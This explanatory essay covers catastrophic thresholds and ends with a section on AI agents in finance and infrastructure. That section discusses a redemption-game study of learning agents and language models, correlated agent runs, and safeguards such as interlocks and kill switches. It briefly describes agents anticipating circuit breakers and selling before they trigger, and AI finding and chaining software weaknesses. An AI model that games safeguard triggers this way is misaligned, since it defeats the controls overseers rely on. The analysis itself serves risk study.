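Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, independently developed a similar model. In their model, crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from one level to a higher one, and nobody notices the change. A planner therefore learns very little from years without a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the planner initially thinks it equally likely that the threshold has or has not been crossed. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the probability that it has been crossed is still about 39 per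 cent.

Guillouet and Martimort conclude that planners who can't observe their predecessors' decisions assume those predecessors were careful. This makes it seem that the threshold hasn't been crossed and is still worth avoiding, so the planners act more cautiously than the best policy would. Guillouet and Martimort offer this as a foundation for the Precautionary Principle, which recommends caution when the consequences of an action are unknown. It is an odd foundation because the caution comes from optimism about the past.

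### Why a planner may retreat and then resume

A planner facing a possible catastrophe can try to avoid triggering it or prepare for it, assuming it is coming. These aims can conflict. Liski and Salanié compare two levels, one for each extreme belief about the past.

Let G be the net gain, over all future time, from raising the level slightly and keeping it there. Let D be the damage a catastrophe would do, D′ the extra damage per unit of level, and ρ the chance of crossing the threshold per unit of level. Let κ < 1 be the factor that discounts the damage for the delay.

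- If the planner knows that a catastrophe is on its way, going higher only makes it worse. The planner should aim for the level at which G = κD′, called Q_D.
- If the planner knows that nothing has been triggered, going higher risks triggering it. The planner should stop exploring at the level where G = κρD, called Q_E.

The first theorem applies when Q_E is below Q_D and the planner starts below both. This happens when the damage is much the same at any level, so that retreating saves little. The planner then keeps climbing and stops somewhere between Q_E and Q_D, at the point where

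G = κ[(1 − legacy) × ρD + legacy × D′]

A planner who stops with a higher legacy stops at a higher level. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and caution would hardly soften it, the planner has little reason to give up the benefits available before it arrives. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their example of an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system, the planner stops at an infection level of 50 if the legacy is 0 and 110 if it is 1. Without the threat of collapse, the target would be 300.

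The second theorem applies when Q_D is below Q_E, which happens when the damage depends strongly on the level at the time of the catastrophe. A dam is an example, since a burst does less harm downstream if the reservoir is half empty. A planner with a large legacy lowers the level to limit the damage. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the reason for keeping the level low disappears. The planner then raises the level again, to Q_E or, if it had already passed Q_E, to its previous maximum. The legacy affects how far and for how long the planner lowers the level, but not the final level.

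A carbon budget gives a simple rule for when to retreat. Suppose each unit of emissions brings a gain of 1 and, if a catastrophe is on its way, adds 3 to its discounted damage. A planner whose emissions have already passed Q_E should retreat if the legacy is above one third. With the figures in the table above, a planner who had just reached 0.6 all at once should take carbon back out of the air for a while, but one with the same preferences who had taken thirty years to reach 0.6 should neither add nor remove any.

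The model combines two older approaches. In hazard-rate models, such as those of Clarke and Reed in 1994, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener in 2011, and van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw in 2017, the chance of catastrophe depends on the current state, and nothing can be learned from the past. Liski and Salanié interpret these as cases where the legacy is always 1. In unknown-threshold models, the legacy is always 0. These include Kemp's 1976 problem of eating a cake of unknown size, Rob's 1991 model of firms that don't know how much customers will buy, Tsur and Zemel's work in the 1990s, and Lemoine and Traeger's 2014 study of climate policy. Li, Crépin and Lindahl review this literature and related laboratory experiments in *The Economics of Tipping Points* (2024).

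The unification is not quite complete because in many hazard-rate models, lowering the level also delays the catastrophe, which Liski and Salanié's constant rate rules out. In their model, any crossing is also final, although a slow system such as an ice sheet may recover from a brief overshoot. Both simplifications make lowering the level look less useful than it might be.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was lenient early in the Covid-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway were strict. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, which fits the fatalism of the first theorem. The strict policies fit the model less well. Liski and Salanié attribute them to a low legacy, but a planner has a reason to reduce infections only under the second theorem, where a low legacy calls for a shorter lockdown.

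### Knowing that more is always worse

When risk doesn't vary smoothly, an agent can often still use its knowledge of which direction can increase the danger. More water behind an earth dam never makes it safer against overtopping, and a higher dose of a toxic drug is never less toxic. A function that never falls as its input rises is called monotone. If the risk is monotone, one safe result shows that every lower level is also safe, and the agent doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

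*Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It adjusts a safety variable s, such as a drug dose, for different values of other variables x, such as a patient's age. Danger rises with s and must not exceed a limit h. The algorithm uses noisy measurements to compute a cautious upper estimate of the danger at each setting. For each x, it finds the highest s at which this estimate equals h. It then tries the one of these settings where the danger is most uncertain.

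With high probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually maps the whole safe region to any desired accuracy. This works because s = 0 is safe for every x, so the agent can always start there. Without monotonicity, the agent may be able to reach some safe settings only by crossing dangerous ones.

Losalka and Scarlett tested the algorithm on a simulated drug trial in which toxicity depended on dose multiplied by age, both on artificial scales. The highest tolerable dose was about 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. The algorithm found this boundary almost exactly and never exceeded it. The proof does not cover these tests, because they set the width of the safety estimates by hand.

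The method still needs some smoothness, because its proof assumes a known limit on how irregular the danger function can be, and a jump exceeds that limit. In a test with a pendulum that must not swing past the upright position, Losalka and Scarlett altered the reward mainly to make it smooth and to ensure that applying no force was always safe.

In their follow-up paper, *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) let the reward and the danger be different functions. For example, a drug's benefit may fall at high doses while its toxicity keeps rising. The algorithm then has to know the fastest rate at which the reward can grow with s and the slowest rate at which the danger can grow. They argue that such requirements cannot be avoided in general. The minimum growth rate is an obstacle for threshold hazards, because many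 of them show no change until shortly before the threshold.

An agent also can't infer from monotonicity whether the next step up is safe. If it can observe only whether the dam has held, an agent at 0.6 knows that everything below is safe but still faces a 50 per cent chance of disaster on the way to 0.8. The algorithm can do better only because it can measure the danger rising.

Some hazards don't consistently rise or fall as the obvious variable increases. Stirring the plutonium tank at Los Alamos made it critical, but continued stirring made it safe within seconds.

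### Searching for the boundary in a simulation

A simulated failure uses only computer time, so a search can cross the threshold repeatedly. If one boundary separates safe levels from unsafe ones, the quickest method is to keep testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that cannot contain the boundary. Ten runs narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. This method cannot be used on a real dam because, on average, about half of the runs end in disaster.

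With several inputs, the boundary is a surface. Maccari, Bersano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling Limit Surface Search Application to Identify Cliff-Edge Effects*, looked for such a surface in simulations of overheated reactor fuel that reproduced the QUENCH-06 experiment. Small changes in the inputs led to two quite different outcomes. Their method uses a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two groups of points, to predict which inputs lead to which outcome, so that new runs can concentrate where the prediction is most doubtful.

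This kind of search finds the boundary in the model, which may be far from the real one if the model omits the weakest part, as the I-35W calculations did. Even in a perfect model, the search can miss a small dangerous region. If the region covers 1 per cent of the possible inputs, 100 random runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and the search cannot refine the boundary until it has found an unsafe point.

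Maccari and colleagues also mention that accident simulations can behave chaotically. If the boundary is fractal, more runs only reveal more detail. Even knowing the boundary may not be enough. With a measurement error as large as the one in Ryzhov and colleagues' simulations, an operator would not know where the plant was relative to the boundary.

### Stopping short by a margin

The oldest substitute is to stop well before the threshold. This requires an estimate of where the danger could begin, but no assumption about how steeply the risk rises.

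Suppose an operator estimates that a dam's threshold is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bell-shaped distribution. To keep the probability of crossing it to one in 1,000, the operator must stop at 0.19, giving up more than 60 per cent of the water the dam could probably hold. If the threshold is fixed, the operator takes this risk once. If it varies every night, the dam has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 nights with the same margin. The right margin therefore depends on which model is true, and the operator often can't tell which from a short safe record.

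The margin also depends on the assumed standard deviation. If the true value is 0.15, stopping at 0.19 carries a 2 per cent risk, twenty times what the operator intended. People often underestimate their own uncertainty, especially about failures they haven't thought of, as at Edenville Dam, where the margin was measured in the wrong quantity.

Sometimes it is too late to keep a safety margin below the lowest estimate of a threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) cites an estimate that the large ice sheets could collapse at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the atmosphere is already above 350.

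Keeping a safety margin also means giving up some benefit. When several people share a threshold, each gains by using up the margin and leaving the others to preserve it.

### Groups that share a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither was binding.

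| What the group didn't know in advance | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (150 chips needed) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm, but when the threshold was unknown, students in 16 of the 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. They had proposed targets averaging about 166 and pledged nearly as much.

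The incentives explain most of this. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that person €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the extra €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for each €1 spent. The group gets back €2, so it would do best to buy all 200.

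The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can face before its members lose the incentive to contribute. If the threshold lies in a range of width W, one chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15/W. That exceeds the chip's net cost of €0.95 only if W is below 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results from 500 students for ranges both narrower and wider than this.

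| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered the loss. Cooperation seems to fall sharply between widths of 10 and 20, although ten groups per row are too few to show how sharply. The first and last rows also match the 2012 results, so they may not be independent evidence.

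Students in these experiments decided only once, but countries can watch what others do and respond. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds. When the groups knew that they needed $120, 90 per cent of them reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent reached $120. Halfway through, some groups in the uncertain condition unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference. A range of $108 to $132 raised contributions in the second half, and 70 per cent of groups reached $120. With ten groups in each condition, however, that improvement could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of the groups with the narrow range reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe.

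The newest replication, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, is larger and complicates the earlier findings. Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups per condition and 200 tokens per group.

| Threshold in tokens | Benchmark | Groups that reached the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
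| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |

With the lower threshold, uncertainty did not reduce contributions, contrary to the earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because their range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. With the higher threshold, uncertainty did reduce contributions, but more than a third of the groups failed even when they knew the exact threshold. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher. They gave more, but only 28 per cent of them reached 150 tokens when the new range was 135 to 165, and 36 per cent when it was 145 to 155.

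In all these experiments except those with a fixed threshold, the players knew the threshold's range and that every value in it was equally likely. Real groups rarely know that much. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find worse results when players don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference.

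## The argument about AI agents, premise by premise

A bound that allows a 40 per cent chance of losing a dam may be correct, but nobody would rely on it. The argument that AI agents could end up in that position has four premises:

1. AI agents act on systems with thresholds, or soon will.
2. Their judgement of which situations are similar does not reliably register those thresholds.
3. Existing safeguards will not always stop them.
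4. The harm cannot be undone.

The conclusion is that these uses fall outside any safety guarantee that assumes a modest Lipschitz constant L. If agents act near thresholds that their measure of similarity misses, L is too large for the guarantee to be useful, or doesn't exist. How much that matters depends on the safeguards and on whether anyone can repair the damage.

### How much agents already do

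Machine-learning trading algorithms account for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). Newer agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions, have less freedom. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, about 80 per cent of respondents had agents that supported human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, and 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

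The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly reported that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that shoppers' agents mostly made recommendations and left the purchase to a person (Breeden, 2026). She added that trading could change quickly and that companies were working to automate the purchase. For now, the premise relies heavily on its qualifier "or soon will".

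Advice can have the same effect as action, though. If a few hundred finance directors ask the same assistant whether to move their deposits, and all follow its advice to do so, the bank loses the money much as if agents had moved it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this risk, in which one member suggested that agents might actively drive customers' behaviour.

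The learned controllers described earlier tuned a test car's steering and lifted a pan of wax off a hotplate. They show that AI can run machines, but neither machine could cause a disaster on the scale of a flooded valley. Agents might also disrupt a power plant whose operator never installed one, by attacking its software. Breeden's most immediate worry is AI that finds weaknesses in software and chains them into an attack, and she wants such weaknesses fixed quickly in energy and telecoms systems as well as in banks. A proof that an agent rarely causes accidents doesn't protect against such an attack, because the attacker intends the damage.

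### The redemption game

Anand and colleagues tested agents at a financial threshold directly. In their simulation, 50 investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem the share now, for a certain payment of 1, or stay. The other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption hurts those who remain. If W investors redeem, each of the others receives

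2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the economy.

| θ | Payment for staying if nobody else redeems | If all 29 other active investors redeem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Redeem |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

Everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the game has two equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank-run model.

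The researchers compared two kinds of agent. One kind, the Q-learning agent, starts with no knowledge of the rules. It keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying each earn in each of 75 bands of θ, and after every try it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the result. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it 25 times.

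The other agents were copies of a large language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each copy received the rules and the formula in a prompt, reasoned in writing and decided once. The researchers called the model separately for each of the 30 investors and ran the whole test three times.

| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ, and the fund always pays | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above it | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, and they split in between |
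| Everyone knows θ, but the fund may default | Redeem far more, even above 0.77 | Almost no change |
| Each sees θ with a small private error, and the fund always pays | Close to theory with tiny errors, too many redemptions with larger ones | Close to theory with either |

The language models split even though all 30 copies had the same prompt and the researchers had set the randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between calls were apparently enough to divide them. At θ = 0.55, some copies stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the better outcome. Others redeemed because they assumed that everyone would play safe, treated each choice as equally likely, or planned for the worst. All of these approaches are defensible, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer one.

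When each copy saw its own slightly wrong value of θ, all concluded that the others would redeem below some cutoff, which in theory is about 0.57. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, this time only because their readings differed.

This removes the unpredictability, but smaller errors make the switch from redeeming to staying steeper, as they do for Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors. The switch's Lipschitz constant is 10 when the largest error is 0.05, and 50 when the largest error is 0.01.

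### The hot stove effect

The Q-learning agents' mistake comes from how they learn. In the version with defaults, a fund at θ = 0.8 pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so staying earns 1.6 on average if everyone stays. An agent that has learned this average correctly cuts its estimate by a tenth after each default, so five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. Such a run happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but the agent has many tries during training.

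From then on the agent redeems, so it learns nothing more about staying. Only its random choices could correct the estimate, and those become rarer. Staying also earns less as the others redeem. Once all 29 have redeemed, staying at θ = 0.8 earns only 1.05 on average, so one default is enough to make an agent whose estimate has just recovered go back to redeeming.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Anand and colleagues tested the explanation by making the losses from default smaller. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents switched to staying at a value of θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning delayed the drift towards redeeming but did not prevent it.

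For a single investor, this is only too much caution, and it would satisfy a rule telling agents to avoid the action with the worst possible result. But when 30 agents redeem from a sound fund, their caution causes the damage. In the safety proofs discussed earlier, an agent in doubt has a harmless option, such as asking a mentor or abstaining, but an agent invested in a fund under pressure may have none.

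### Whether an agent can work out the threshold

Learned measures of similarity can miss the quantity that matters, as the tests with hot wax and with numbers in sentences showed. But the language models in the redemption game did not need such a measure. They calculated how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, and their answers were almost exactly right. In the version with defaults, their largest error was at θ = 0.55, where their answers averaged 13.6 and the correct figure is 13.3. When the researchers replaced the formula with a description in everyday language, the models redeemed about as often as before.

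This is a serious objection to the second premise, and it should grow stronger as models improve. It holds as long as somebody supplies the right facts. The prompt gave each copy the number of investors and the cost of selling assets, whereas depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had to guess. At Edenville Dam, anyone could calculate the distance between the water and the crest, but that was the wrong measure of whether the dam would fail.

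When the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming, even though the threshold was the same. The researchers suspect that financial language triggers a caution the model learned in training.

### Sharper signals and faster exits

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, assume that AI investors are rational and ask what happens when they are also better informed and faster than people. Each investor runs or stays. Staying costs c, and it pays b only if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. If all investors are equally fast and each sees θ with a private error, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below c/b. More accurate signals do not change that cutoff, but they make the investors'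 response all or nothing, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model.

Speed, by contrast, moves the cutoff. Suppose a fraction μ of investors are AI agents that always get out in time, while people who run succeed only with probability p. The cutoff is then

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, a financial system fails if its resilience is below 0.30 when all the investors are human, 0.40 when half are AI agents, and 0.50 when all are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive if all its investors were human, but fail if half or all of them were AI agents. Shared data could make matters worse. If public information is accurate enough compared with what each agent knows privately, both equilibria return, and the agents may all run in response to the public signal.

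Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks, making ordinary days calmer but rare crises faster and more severe. That would mislead anyone who estimates L from experience, because the estimate would fall while the true threshold got steeper.

Their argument is theoretical, and the values of p and μ here are only illustrations. Some experimental evidence points towards stability. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) finds that language models rely more on fundamentals than people do and don't reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create. Fewer bubbles would mean fewer crashes to amplify, although a market without bubbles can still suffer a run.

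The Bank of England's warning of June 2026 was conditional too. Breeden said agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift. In November, the Financial Policy Committee warned agents could speed up deposit movements and leave less time to respond. According to Business Quarter, this could happen even if every agent works as intended.

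### How small actions cross a threshold together

The bank in the earlier example could survive 43 withdrawals by its 100 depositors, but not 44. Suppose each depositor has an agent with a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing on a day of bad news. Some agents are copies of one model and always reach the same decision, and the rest decide independently.

| Number of copies | Average withdrawals | Chance of crossing the threshold |
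|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 30 | 16% |
| 50 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% |

Every agent withdraws equally often in every row, so testing any one of them would give the same result. Yet 20 copies are enough to make a crisis nearly 80 times as likely, because copies make the same decision together. When agents decide independently, some withdraw but others usually stay.

A guarantee for one agent can completely miss the risk from many agents acting at once. One withdrawal moves the total by 1, so under a Lipschitz bound it adds at most L to the risk. A hundred simultaneous withdrawals move the total by 100 and could add up to 100L. The same applies to an electricity grid. If 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each run the same software and start when the price drops, each charger is behaving normally, but together they add 700 megawatts of demand at once, roughly the output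 of a large generating unit.

The assumption that copies act alike is questionable because the identical language models in the redemption game disagreed. The Q-learning agents all switched at the same point, even though they trained separately. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and regulators need to know how agents' decisions correlate under stress. The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market to study this in *Project Logos* (2026).

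### Safeguards that need no Lipschitz constant

An interlock is a device that blocks an action under set conditions, even if the operator or agent attempts it. Suppose holding and releasing water are both safe when a reservoir is between 0.40 and 0.50 of its capacity. An interlock could force a release above 0.48 and forbid one below 0.42. The agent then chooses freely only where neither action is dangerous, so how steeply the risk rises at 0.50 no longer matters. This is the best reply to the whole argument, because a guarantee based on a modest L applies again within the permitted range.

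The interlock has to measure the right quantity and work every time the agent reaches the limit. If it fails once in 1,000 uses and a cautious human operator reaches the limit once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. An agent that stores as much water as the rules allow might reach the limit every day, and the same interlock would then fail about once every three years. A good safety record under human operators may therefore be weak evidence that the same equipment is safe under an agent.

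A circuit breaker halts trading across a market when prices fall by a set amount. Anand and colleagues recommend such measures because they work whatever kind of AI investors use. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that these measures have contained volatility from high-speed trading, but doubt that they will stop agents that can anticipate them and trade in several markets. A known trigger is also a threshold, because an agent that expects trading to stop after a 7 per cent fall has a reason to sell at 6 per cent.

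They suggest that central banks commit to lending automatically in a crisis, without waiting for a human decision. If agents know that this lending will stop prices from falling beyond a certain point, they gain nothing by running in the hope of a deeper fall, much as deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to run. The commitment could also encourage risk-taking, as Diamond and Dybvig warned about central banks that always rescue banks.

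*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has called for a kill switch for AI. Breeden has raised the idea of one that would stop trading across a whole market. Whether a kill switch helps depends on the state in which it leaves the system. If the water is already above the danger level, switching off the agent that should be releasing it makes things worse. In a market, switching off agents that normally buy could leave sellers with nobody to sell to.

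Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time. They help if the extra time lets someone notice a warning or respond, but a slow approach to a fixed, unseen threshold is as dangerous as a fast one. They also have to cover all the agents together. If each of the 100 depositors' agents can withdraw at most 0.4 a day, the bank loses at most 40 on the first day and survives, but it can fail on the second. The limit gives the bank one more day, which is valuable if the bank uses it to borrow from the central bank.

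Human approval has similar limits. Breeden considers it unrealistic for people to approve every action an agent takes. Danielsson and Uthemann add that people can't supervise decisions at machine speed, and that competition rewards firms that stop trying to. Even a careful reviewer sees only one small withdrawal at a time. Approval is more useful for a few large actions, but only if the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. For example, the analysts who checked the load on the I-35W bridge after it collapsed would have approved that load.

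The premise that existing safeguards "will not always stop" an agent is almost certainly true, but so is the same claim about every safeguard against human error. Processing plants cut criticality accidents from about one a year in each of two countries to about one a decade, without a safeguard that always worked. The premise supports the argument only where agents weaken existing protection, by reaching its limits more often, acting faster than it can respond, or acting together.

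### What can be undone

The redemption game is weak evidence for the last premise. When all 30 agents redeem at θ = 0.8, each receives 1 instead of an average of 1.6, a mistake an investor can recover from. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities covered every deposit. A bank can also refund a payment an agent made in error, although Breeden notes that the industry still has to settle who is liable.

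The survey's figures on how agents are used come from finance, while the clearest cases of permanent harm are physical. Deaths from a flood or radiation can't be undone, even if the water recedes or the chain reaction stops. The full argument is therefore strongest for an agent that runs a dam or a chemical plant and weaker for most of the agents in the survey.

Even in finance, though, reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. Suppose agents withdraw 60 from the bank in the example, discover that the bad news was false and put the money back the next morning. To pay them, the bank had to sell loans worth 57 for 40. It now has 60 in cash and 33 in loans but owes its depositors 100, so it is insolvent even though every withdrawal has been reversed.
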